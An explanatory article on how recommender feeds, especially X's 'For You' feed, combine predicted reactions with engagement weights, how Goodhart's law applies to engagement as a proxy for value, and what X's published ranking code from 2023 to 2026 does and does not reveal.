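# Engagement weights and what a recommender system optimises

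## How a ranked feed is built and where the weights enter

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items for a particular person, such as films on Netflix, products on Amazon or posts on a social network. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X (Twitter until 2023), it produces the feed, the scrolling list of posts that a user sees on opening the app. Before 2016, Twitter showed users the posts and retweets of the accounts they followed, newest first. Twitter and Instagram introduced ranking that year and Reddit followed in 2021, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). The paper also finds that most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement. The order matters because users don't scroll through the whole feed. Instagram reported that its users in 2016 saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, a figure cited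 by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*.

Engagement is any reaction to a post that the platform records, such as a like, a reply, a share, a click or the number of seconds a person spends looking at it. Muting or reporting a post also counts, so engagement does not imply approval.

Narayanan explains in the same essay why platforms rank by engagement. A company may want advertising revenue, returning users and perhaps some civic good. An algorithm can't use these goals directly to decide which post to show someone first, because nobody has a good way to measure how that single choice affects them in the long term. Reactions arrive immediately and for every post, so platforms use engagement as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the actual goal. Goodhart's law is the tendency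 of a proxy to stop tracking its target once people select or optimise for the proxy.

A platform can predict many reactions to a post but can show posts in only one order, so it has to decide how much a likely reply counts relative to a likely like. It does this with engagement weights, which are fixed numbers. The system multiplies each predicted reaction by its weight, then adds up the results. X, the best-documented case, published its weights and much of its code in 2023, and a new set of weights in 2026. Narayanan, writing about the 2023 release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, noted that no major platform had published its engagement formula before.

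### One request, stage by stage

Each time a user opens the "For You" tab on X, the company's servers assemble a feed. X (2026) describes the process in the documentation that accompanies its code. The servers first fetch context about the user, mainly their recent engagement and the accounts they follow, and then look for posts.

The supply is every post by other users that the feed could show. It contains many millions of posts, too many to examine one by one while the user waits. The part of the supply that comes from accounts the user follows is the user's inventory. The first major stage of the request, retrieval, cuts the supply down to a candidate pool, the set of posts that the system will score.

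X fills the pool from two sources. A service called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. Phoenix, the machine-learning part of the system, searches for posts from everyone else. One half of its search model turns the user's history into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a point in an abstract space. The other half does the same for every post, and the search returns the posts nearest to the user. Narayanan points out that retrieval can be rough because it only has to select posts, not rank them.

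The size of the pool has varied between versions of the code. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reconstructs the 2023 system and estimates roughly 1,500 posts, about half of them from followed accounts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) gives about 1,700 for the version that X released in 2025. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, based on the August 2026 code, gives a few thousand.

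Before scoring, the system attaches details to each candidate post, such as its text, its author and the length of any video. It also removes ineligible posts, including duplicates, posts past an age limit, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted, and posts containing muted words.

The surviving candidates go to the predictors. A predictor is a model that learns from past behaviour to estimate how likely a given user is to react to a given post in a given way. Narayanan summarises the logic of most such models as a question: how did people similar to this user engage with posts similar to this post? X's current system uses a single large model for all its predictions. The model is a transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI. For each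 candidate, it returns one probability per action. The documentation of May 2026 lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, expanding a photo, following the author, muting the author and reporting the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty as of August.

These predictions are specific to each viewer, so the same post can have a high reply probability for one person and a very low one for another. X's model also scores each candidate post independently, so a post's probabilities for a given viewer don't depend on which other posts are in the pool.

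Next the system uses the weights to combine each post's probabilities into one number, the post's score. The formula for this is called the value model. X then adjusts the scores, for example by lowering those of repeated posts from one author, and sorts the candidates from highest to lowest.

X checks the top-scoring posts once more and removes any that are deleted, spam or violent. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August 2026 code selects 50 posts and displays 35, and the extra posts make up for those removed in this last check. The system then adds advertisements and suggested accounts to follow before showing the feed.

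Facebook builds its feed in a similar way. Meta describes four steps for ranking posts from a user's own connections: gather the inventory (posts from friends, followed Pages and joined Groups), consider thousands of signals about each post, make predictions from those signals, and combine the predictions into a "relevance score" that sets the order. More than 100 models make these predictions. Some predict survey answers rather than engagement, because Meta also asks people whether a post was worth their time and trains models on their responses. Unlike X, which ranks posts from followed and unfollowed accounts together, Facebook ranks posts from connections first and then inserts recommended ones.

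The result of this process is exposure, which is how often users are shown posts of a given kind. Amplification is exposure relative to a baseline, which must be stated for the term to have a definite meaning. A common measure is the amplification ratio, which Huszár and colleagues introduced in earlier work on Twitter. It divides the likelihood that people see a set of posts in the ranked feed by the likelihood that they see it in a reverse-chronological one. If posts of some kind reach 12% of users through the ranked feed and 8% through the chronological feed, the ratio is 1.5. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) applies the measure to X's "For You" and "Following" tabs, but cautions that the tabs differ in their pool of content as well as in their ranking, because only "For You" includes posts from accounts that the user doesn't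 follow. A ratio above 1 may therefore reflect retrieval as well as the scores.

### The value model

The weights enter at one point in this chain, between the predictions and the sort. For a given user and a given post,

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where p₁ is the predicted probability of the first kind of reaction, w₁ is the weight on that reaction, and so on through all n kinds. More compactly, score = Σ (weight × predicted probability). Reactions that X takes as welcome, such as likes and reposts, have positive weights. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones, so that a post which a user would probably want to be rid of sinks.

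A model might predict that a certain user has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 2% chance of replying to it and a 0.1% chance of giving negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested". These probabilities are invented, but the weights are three that X published in 2023.

| Reaction | Predicted probability | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| Reply | 0.02 | 13.5 | 0.270 |
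| Negative feedback | 0.001 | −74 | −0.074 |
| **Score** | | | **0.246** |

The reply term supplies most of the total, although the user is five times as likely to like the post as to reply to it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of negative feedback is enough to cancel the like's contribution.

A score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Suppose a second post has a 30% chance of a like, a 0.5% chance of a reply and the same 0.1% chance of negative feedback. Its score is 0.15 + 0.0675 − 0.074, or about 0.144. The first post ranks higher, even though this user is three times as likely to like the second.

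Li and Gao note that X's weights of August 2026 put a reply at 5 instead of 13.5. With that change and the other two weights unchanged, the first post scores 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.074 = 0.076 and the second 0.15 + 0.025 − 0.074 = 0.101. The order reverses even though the posts, the user and the model's predictions are the same.

Li and Gao treat estimating how a user will react as a forecasting task, and setting how much each reaction is worth as a judgment that the platform makes. Records of what users go on to do can test a forecast, but they can't show that 13.5 was the correct weight for a reply, because that depends on what the ranking is for. This is a large part of why outsiders find the weights so interesting. The weights are also few and much easier to read than a neural network.

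Platforms other than X also use a weighted sum. In Narayanan's reconstruction, Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric, introduced in 2018, multiplied a machine-learned probability for each type of interaction by a weight that staff set by hand, added the results, and adjusted the total for how close the user was to the person posting. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* describes a linear combination of engagement predictions as the typical core of a ranking algorithm, but adds that the full version often has hundreds more terms and changes the weights depending on context. YouTube is a partial exception, since by Narayanan's account its main objective is a single quantity, how long a user will probably watch a video.

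### From the weights to a purpose

People who read the published weights usually infer from them what the platform values. The explanatory website *Engagement Weight Calculator* lists the 2023 numbers and says that they "reveal what Twitter optimizes for". It notes that the weight for a reply that the author answers, 75, is 150 times the weight for a like, 0.5, and concludes that Twitter put conversation far above passive consumption. It attributes this choice to the advertising that people see while they wait for answers. The newsletter codepointer draws a similar conclusion from the January 2026 code in *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, writing that the formula "reveals what the algorithm values".

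A common criticism of X is that it optimises for argument, because replies matter more than likes and people reply when they are annoyed. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) comes close to this view. It reports on research by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. The article describes an algorithm that gives heavy weight to a user's likely engagement, "especially replying". It also says that people are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with, which on this account makes feeds drift toward outrage.

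Interpreting a high reply weight as a reward for argument assumes that replies come mostly from disagreement, which the weight itself doesn't show. Li and Gao start from the same weight but see replies in nearly the opposite way. They class a reply as slow and reflective, since it takes reading and composing, and a like as a fast reaction. They see a high reply weight as consistent with a platform that favours effort because effort is a better sign of a post's quality.

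Whichever view of replies one holds, getting from a published number to a statement about X's goals involves the same five steps. Each step involves a separate claim, and a reader could accept one and reject the next.

1. **The published weights are those in use.** When X's servers build a feed today, they multiply the predicted probability of a reply by the number that X has made public.

2. **A larger weight means that the reaction counts for more in the ranking.** The weight on a reply exceeds the weight on a like, so the prospect of replies does more than the prospect of likes to decide which post comes first.

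3. **A higher score means more exposure.** Posts that seem likely to draw replies end up on more screens than they would if the reply weight were lower.

4. **What users see reflects the ranking and not merely what others post.** If a feed is full of quarrels, the ranking has favoured them, and the feed is not just passing on a supply that was already quarrelsome.

5. **What the formula rewards is what the system optimises.** The formula rewards predicted replies, so replies are what X's feed is for. Add the premise that replies are mostly disputes, and X optimises for argument.

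## Goodhart's law when the proxy is engagement

The five steps lead from a formula to a purpose, but they don't establish whether a feed that follows the formula is good. That depends on how closely the score, which is the proxy, tracks the target. The target may be a post's value to the user who sees it. It may also be the post's value to other people, including those it attacks.

People react to posts for many reasons besides valuing them. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) gives the examples of an angry reply, a click to find out more about an item, and an addictive video that someone watches out of temptation. Even a like is ambiguous, since Twitter users also liked posts to bookmark them or to end a conversation. Better predictions wouldn't solve this problem, because a perfect predictor would still forecast an angry reply that the formula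 counts like any other.

### Users who act against their own preferences

Temptation is especially hard to detect, because a person who can't stop scrolling looks much like a person who is enjoying the feed. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the platform to a party host who notices that the guests have emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guests want more, when they would rather have the bowl out of reach. If they had emptied a bowl of salad, the host would probably be right to conclude that they wanted more.

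In their model, a user views items one after another, and two processes govern whether the user goes on. System 1 is impulsive and responds only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. Four quantities determine the outcome:

- p, or "moreishness", is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next item without deliberating.
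- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item while system 2 remains interested.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.

A session has two parts. In the first, the user still gets something out of the feed, and this lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, the user has had enough but carries on for as long as each item appeals to system 1, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. This gives

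expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second expression is negative, the user stays away from the platform altogether. The table shows invented cases with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | Items viewed | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
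| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.833 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.933 | 15 | 7.5 |

The last two feeds produce sessions of the same length, so a platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only moreishness, the feed with the most engagement gives the user a net utility of exactly zero. If the feed becomes any more moreish, the user quits abruptly, although the platform's figures had only improved until then.

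Moreish items may also be more enjoyable, in which case engagement is a good guide up to a point. Suppose each item's value in the example above rises by 0.4 times p. Net utility then climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, and falls to zero near p = 0.9. The number of items viewed rises throughout, from 10 at the start to 11 at the peak and almost 19 when net utility reaches zero.

The platform in this model wants its users to be happy, so the harm comes only from treating behaviour as preference, not from greed. The model also simplifies by measuring engagement as session length instead of a weighted sum, and by using content that doesn't adapt to the user during a session. It assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count, which a user who likes spending an evening on videos might dispute.

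### Four kinds of failure

Selecting hard for an imperfect proxy can make matters worse, whatever makes it imperfect. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, and better weights help much more with some than with others.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the target plus random error, so selecting for high scores also selects for large errors. Suppose value and score both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) across posts, with a correlation of 0.5. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, a post's expected value is the correlation times its score. A post 3 standard deviations above average on score is therefore only 1.5 above average on value, on average. Individual posts vary around that figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.87, so roughly 4% of these top scorers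 are worth less than an average post. The highest-scoring post is still the best choice, since expected value rises with score, but its value tends to be less far above average than its score.

Better weights reduce this kind of failure. If a new set raised the correlation to 0.8, a post 3 standard deviations up on the new score would have an expected value of 2.4. No set of weights removes the problem entirely, because selecting for high scores on an inexact measure also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) nevertheless describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest form to beat, using Bayes' rule, which here means discounting each score for its likely error. In a feed, this helps only if the error differs between kinds of post, since halving every score leaves the order unchanged. Marking down political posts more than others, because replies to them reveal less about value,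 would change the order.

In extremal Goodhart, a proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. This happens either because someone fitted too simple a relationship to ordinary cases or because the relationship itself changes past some point. Among everyday posts, those more likely to get a reply may well be more interesting. But the posts most likely to get replies may be those where many people are berating someone. Lowering the reply weight would keep some of these posts from the top, but it would also undervalue replies in the range where they were informative. Because a fixed weight values replies the same across the whole range, changing the formula is a more direct fix, for instance by capping what replies can contribute.

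Causal Goodhart involves intervention, such as redesigning the app in a way that changes how reactions come about. Ranking existing posts is selection instead. Milli and colleagues mention a likely case of the causal kind. After Twitter made videos play automatically, a video view presumably became a weaker signal, because views could rise without any change in what people valued. A smaller weight on views would correct for this, as long as someone re-estimates the weights after each redesign.

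Adversarial Goodhart requires other people with their own goals. Once posters know that replies count heavily, some will write posts designed to draw replies. The platform can shift weight to reactions that are harder to provoke, but posters can adapt again, so no fixed set of weights will solve the problem permanently.

### Why the tail of the error matters

The expected value of 1.5 in the regressional example relied on normal distributions, in which huge errors are extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) examine other distributions in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They write the proxy as the target plus an independent error, keep only the fraction of options that score highest on the proxy, and calculate how the target changes as that fraction shrinks.

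When the target and the error are both normally distributed, the target keeps improving as selection on the proxy gets stricter, although the correlation between proxy and target within the top group fades very slowly. If the errors instead follow a power law, a thick-tailed distribution in which enormous values are rare but do occur, and the target has a ceiling, the target's expected value first rises with stricter selection and then drops sharply. It eventually returns to the average of all the options. A target with a ceiling can't produce an extreme score, so the options at the very top are there because of error. If the target has the thicker tail, the proxy becomes an excellent guide to it at the top.

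El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective a system can safely be when errors have thick tails. If the correlation between proxy and target is 0.9, selecting less than about the top half can backfire. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. X's August 2026 code displays 35 posts out of a few thousand candidates, or roughly the top 1%. No engagement formula correlates nearly that well with value, so the risk of backfiring depends heavily on whether the errors really have thick tails.

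Nobody seems to know how often the error between proxy and target has a long tail in real applications, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, call for empirical work on the question. One reason to doubt that feeds have such tails is that if every term of the score is a probability times a fixed weight, no post can score arbitrarily high. But harm may have no such limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that when the proxy is well behaved and the target has a long tail of very bad outcomes, the error has that long tail too. A post with a good but unremarkable score could then be disastrous. They describe this part of their discussion as somewhat speculative.

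The assumption that error is independent of value is also doubtful, since the posts that attract the most misleading engagement may be the worst ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption. They find that when the variables are normal and value varies more than error, value still rises without limit as selection tightens, even though the correlation between proxy and value within the top group goes to zero. This outcome, which they call "benign", shows that a vanishing correlation is not in itself a sign of harm. In their second case, the errors have a heavy tail and large errors tend to accompany low value, and the expected value of what is selected falls to its minimum.

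El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender. Each piece of content is represented by a single number, and the user has an innate preference of 0.2 that drifts towards the content they have already consumed. In each of 100 rounds, the user says whether the number should be higher or lower, and the algorithm adjusts it. The system's hypothetical designers choose the size of these adjustments using a measure of satisfaction that is correct except that it underestimates how strongly past content pulls on the user's preference.

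Across 100,000 randomly drawn settings, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, less than 2% of the highest possible goal score of 56,539.

The paper states that this example is not compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice. The simulation has no posts, other users or engagement weights, and its proxy fails because of a wrong assumption about addiction, not a misread reaction. The size of the collapse also depends heavily on how the simulation scores satisfaction. Each round contributes 1/(0.00001 + the squared distance between the content and the user's current preference), so one perfect match scores 100,000, more than the best setting earned in all 100 rounds. A few near-perfect matches can therefore determine most of the total. The simulation does show that a correlation of 0.8 across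 all settings does not guarantee that the setting with the highest proxy score also produces high satisfaction.

### Attempts to aim at value

If the problem is that reactions are imperfect evidence of value, one remedy is to estimate how good that evidence is. Milli and colleagues tried this at Twitter. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no property of each recommendation and estimated its probability from everything the user did. To connect the hidden property to the data, they needed an anchor, a reaction whose meaning they could assume. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody who clicks it values the tweet.

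The data covered three days of interactions with the notifications that Twitter's algorithms send to recommend tweets. The researchers used a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events depend on which, to represent facts such as that a user must open a tweet before replying to it. For calibration, they compared notifications sent at random with ones Twitter's algorithm had picked. They assumed that none of the random notifications had value and that half of the algorithm's picks did.

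From a starting probability of 0.5, a click raised the estimated probability of value to 0.65, watching a video to 0.77, a reply to 0.93 and a retweet to 0.95. Unlike a weighted sum of separate reactions, the model could also weigh one behaviour differently depending on another. A long stay in the app was strong evidence of value if the user had entered through the notification (0.91), but much weaker if the user was already there and clicked on it (0.64).

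These estimates depend heavily on the diagram. People tend to open a tweet before they click "See less often", and a version of the model that ignored this put the probability of value after opening a tweet at 0.32, so opening a tweet counted against it. The researchers preferred the version whose results matched their expectations, so the match is only weak support for it. They list comparison with users' survey answers as a further test, but did not carry it out.

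A second remedy is to change what the system shows so that it can learn what its current recommendations never reveal. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that offers two items at a time. Popular items please everybody moderately, while niche items please a small fraction of users a great deal and mildly disappoint the rest. The user picks one item or neither, and engagement counts every pick equally, however much the user likes the item.

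When the fraction of niche lovers is small enough, the policy that maximises engagement always shows only popular items, so it can't reveal which users are niche lovers. An alternative policy, called PEAR, starts with one item of each kind. It doesn't switch to popular items until a user's choices make a taste for niche items less likely than it seemed at the outset.

How much engagement PEAR loses depends on how much the platform values future visits. If only the current visit matters, PEAR loses 10.6% of engagement and raises average utility by 29.3%. With a discount factor of 0.99, meaning that each visit counts for 99% as much as the one before, it loses 0.12% of engagement and raises average utility by 53.4%. These averages are for the limit where niche lovers become vanishingly rare and their enjoyment correspondingly large. If 1 user in 100 loves the niche, that user's base utility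 in the model is 99 per niche item and everyone else's is −1. The 53.4% therefore reflects a very large gain for very few people, and the typical user gains nothing. In numerical tests with less extreme distributions and less prior knowledge, a similar policy still improved utility considerably with little loss of engagement.

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested a third remedy, which is to predict what users would like to want. They first asked 898 participants how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and trained one model on each kind of answer. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles. Each then received one recommendation from the remaining ten, chosen by predicted actual preference, predicted ideal preference or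 chance. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have picked different articles.

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (7-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (7-point scale) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (7-point scale) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
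| Likely to use the service again (7-point scale) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Participants who got the ideal recommendation were also willing to pay about 19% more per month for the service. However, the experiment used a single article, which everyone had to read whether or not they had chosen it, and the outcomes after the click come from participants' answers to questions, not their later behaviour. It therefore doesn't show whether people would keep returning to a feed of articles they ought to read. Participants also enjoyed the tempting article more, so the ideal-preference feed isn't clearly more valuable unless enjoyment counts for nothing.

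### How large the gap is

A flawed proxy can still be far better than none, and engagement carries information about value. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, articles chosen by predicted actual preference beat randomly chosen ones on every outcome, including whether readers felt better off. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) had 806 Twitter users rate tweets from the platform's engagement-based feed and the latest tweets from accounts they followed. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, according to a summary by Pandey and Milli, but not its choices of political tweets. This suggests that the gap between engagement and value is modest for most posts and larger for politics, so a single correlation for a whole feed, like the 0.5 used above, would hide the political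 gap that people worry about most.

Asking people what they want can also mislead, because they may give the answer that makes them look good. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to reduce this bias by having young American adults build a feed for an invented person instead of for themselves. Participants built feeds with more reliable sources than an engagement-maximising feed, and found them more satisfying. They blamed the platforms' rankings for the low-quality posts they engaged with. The study had only 20 participants and deliberately excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so it describes how people experience a gap between the two, but not how common or large such gaps are.

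*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of value to other people, run around the 2024 US presidential election. For up to six months, a browser extension gave 9,386 desktop users either the normal ranking of their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or one of five alternatives. These alternatives promoted, for example, posts that appeal to both Republicans and Democrats, or news from credible outlets.

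Across the five alternatives combined, hostility towards the other party fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. But participants also reported slightly fewer positive experiences on the platforms. Engagement hardly changed, with time spent falling by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rising by 0.32 on X. The effects are all small, and the extension couldn't change the feeds on people's phones.

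## What published ranking code includes and omits

The first of the five steps is that X's published weights are the ones its servers use today. This could be false because the weights are out of date, or because the public code never quite matched the code on the servers.

### The releases from 2023 to 2026

Twitter published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023, but the code didn't include the engagement weights. Narayanan explains in his analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the weights need frequent adjustment while the code changes little, so Twitter stored them separately and had to publish them separately. Twitter revised the published weights file within days. CSMaP, New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported that a reply was worth 27 retweets. In the 2023 weights used in the example above, a reply is worth 13.5 retweets, so the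 revision probably halved its value. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) still gave the figure of 27.

Twitter held back its trained models and the data behind them, since releasing either would have violated users' privacy. It also held back the training code for most of the classifiers that detect rule-breaking tweets, because it worried that people would use it to evade detection.

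X rarely updated the code it published in 2023, although its owner, Elon Musk, had pledged to keep it up to date. Social Media Today wrote in January 2026 that X had never updated it, but Bekavac and Mayer audited a version from 2025. Musk also said that AI alone had driven the feed since November 2025, so anyone who quoted the 2023 weights after that was describing a system that X had replaced.

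On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to release the new system's code within a week, and to repeat this every four weeks with notes on what had changed (PPC Land, 2026). The code appeared on 20 January without the weights, which X withheld "for security reasons". X was probably worried that people who knew the weights would write posts to exploit them, as in adversarial Goodhart. Narayanan had argued in 2023 that this risk doesn't in principle justify secrecy, because a platform can detect gaming and make its ranking more resistant to it. X evidently came to accept the risk, since it published the weights less than seven months after withholding them.

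The newsletter codepointer used the January formula to infer what X values. The formula showed which reactions entered the sum and whether each counted for or against a post, but it had no numbers, so a reader could not tell whether a reply counted for more than a like.

The next update listed in X's documentation is dated 15 May, about sixteen weeks after the January release. It added code for placing advertisements and a service called Grox, which classifies posts (as spam, for example). It also included a small trained version of the Phoenix model and a script that uses this model to run retrieval and then ranking, the same order as in the live system. The documentation still gave the scoring formula without the values of the weights.

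On 13 August, X published the weights, along with the code that filters posts and code for training the models. The release made the public codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, describes the weights as the real coefficients of the production system. X has updated the repository often since then, so even the August weights need to be cited with a date.

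### What the August release left out

Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) observed that the August code disclosed more of the rules, but not all of them. X withheld the prompts for its Grok-based classifiers, which are the written instructions the language model uses to judge posts. It also withheld some of the rules for labelling posts and accounts. Outsiders can therefore see that the system removes spam, but not everything that leads it to treat a post as spam. The engagement weights make no difference to a post that the system removes.

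For the posts that remain, the score also depends on the model's predictions. These depend on the model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that a neural network learns in training. Engineers often call these parameters "weights" too, but they are separate from the engagement weights.

As far as its May documentation shows, X has published parameters only for a miniature model. That model represents each user and post as a list of 256 numbers and has two processing layers, while the transformers behind chatbots usually have dozens. Outsiders can use it to see how the parts fit together, but its predictions may differ from the full model's, and a small difference in the predicted probability of a reply can reverse the order of two posts.

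The missing training data matters even more. Narayanan argues that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave much more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm, because the data contains the patterns of behaviour that a model uses to make recommendations.

The same ranking code and engagement weights can order posts differently if the models are trained on different users. Suppose two companies train X's code, one on users who mostly reply to argue and the other on users who mostly reply to help. For a political post and a request for gardening advice, the first model might predict reply probabilities of 3% and 1%, and the second 1% and 3%. With X's August weight of 5 for replies, a 3% probability adds 0.15 to a post's score and a 1% probability adds 0.05. If everything else is equal, the political post ranks first on one network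 and second on the other.

TechCrunch's list of what X released in August includes the ranking code, the model configuration, the filters and the signal weights, but no production data. X is unlikely to publish the full record of what its users clicked, muted and reported, because of privacy concerns. Narayanan thought in 2023 that the same concerns generally ruled out releasing trained models. X's release of a miniature model suggests that platforms can sometimes release models, at least small ones.

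Platforms also run A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users a changed version of the system, so published weights may not apply to everyone. An experiment switch is a setting that turns on a feature or changes a number for those users without changing the code. If X were testing a reply weight of 8 on a tenth of its users, the 5 in its repository could be the correct standard value and still be wrong for millions of feeds. TechCrunch's list doesn't mention a record of the switches in use, and without one outsiders can't tell which users get the published numbers.

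### The researchers' objections

Three researchers criticised the January release in interviews with Engadget, and X has since answered some of their objections.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the January code "redacted". He objected that X was giving the impression that outsiders could audit its feed when they couldn't. Users had already begun to post advice based on the code, including one post with more than 350,000 views that said X would reward conversation. Thickstun replied that nobody could draw such conclusions from what X had released. The August release largely resolves the complaint about redaction because it includes the weights and the filtering code. People can now at least check whether the formula gives predicted replies a large positive weight.

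Thickstun was also troubled that more of the decisions now happen inside neural networks that even X's engineers don't fully understand, a problem that publishing more code can't solve. X presents the same change as an achievement, saying it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most of the rules of thumb from its system. A hand-engineered feature is a signal defined by a programmer and visible in the code. The new model learns what matters in a user's history, so reading the code now reveals less about the ranking than it did in 2023. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* likewise questioned how much the January release could clarify without the training data or the final model.

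Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, simulates social media platforms to test other ways of ranking posts. He said outsiders had the code to run X's algorithm but not the model that the code needs. Before May, they would have had to train their own model. The miniature model removed that obstacle, and Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch in August that people outside the company could run the ranker themselves. That is useful for simulations like Lazzaroni's, but reproducing a real person's feed would also require the production parameters, the person's full history and the candidate pool for that request.

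X's 2023 formula already multiplied predicted probabilities by weights, and the new system mainly changed how those predictions are made. Lazzaroni therefore overstated the change by saying that the 2023 system scored posts by their actual numbers of likes and shares, while the new one uses predictions.

Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University most wanted to see the training data, because a model that learns from biased data may remain biased whatever else its designers do. The August release doesn't address this concern, since training code shows how X turns data into a model but not what the data contained.

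### Whether the public code is the live code

On 15 July 2026, Musk promised to open X's entire codebase once the company had checked it for security flaws. He also said that X would invite third parties to verify that the live system matches the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Hutchinson (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. No third party appears to have published such a verification, so the claim that the August weights are live rests on X's word.

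A reviewer with access to X's servers could compare the code and settings running there with the repository, but would have to repeat the comparison whenever the weights changed. An outsider would have to record someone's feed, run the published ranker on the same history and candidate posts, and check whether the order matched, but nobody outside X has everything this requires.

Outsiders can test simpler rules. The January code removed posts more than a day old, so a week-old post in a "For You" feed at that time would have suggested that the live system differed from the published code. But a feed of only recent posts would not be evidence about the weight on replies.

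X also lets users who have posted at least ten times in the past month download a file from a settings page called "Under the Hood". The file shows whether X has put labels on their account or posts that might limit who sees them. X's stated aim is to let people find out for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). In September, X began to include cases where local laws had reduced a post's visibility (Washenko, 2026, *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*). The tool may help people who suspect that X is hiding their posts, although Begeek found that it provides mostly aggregate statistics. It isn't an independent check, because X compiles the file, and it covers labels rather than engagement weights.

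There are still reasons to think the code is broadly genuine. CSMaP found the 2023 release heavily redacted but saw nothing to suggest it was inauthentic. The release also exposed a boost for paying subscribers, which CSMaP thought might interest the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. A company inventing code for show would probably have left the boost out.

The published settings are more doubtful than the published structure, because rewriting a ranking system takes months, while changing a weight takes moments and need not leave a trace in the public code. The August weights were plausibly X's standard values when it published them, but they are less likely to be the current values for every user. The 2023 weights are no guide to what X's servers do now.

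### What the code does establish

Code is much better evidence that a feature exists than of how much it matters. The 2023 release showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of subscribers' tweets by two to four. Twitter's page for subscribers had advertised priority for their replies but hadn't mentioned a boost for their ordinary tweets. The code didn't show how many more people saw those tweets because of the boost, which only Twitter could have measured. Filters, such as the one for muted words, are also easy to confirm because they can be understood without the trained model.

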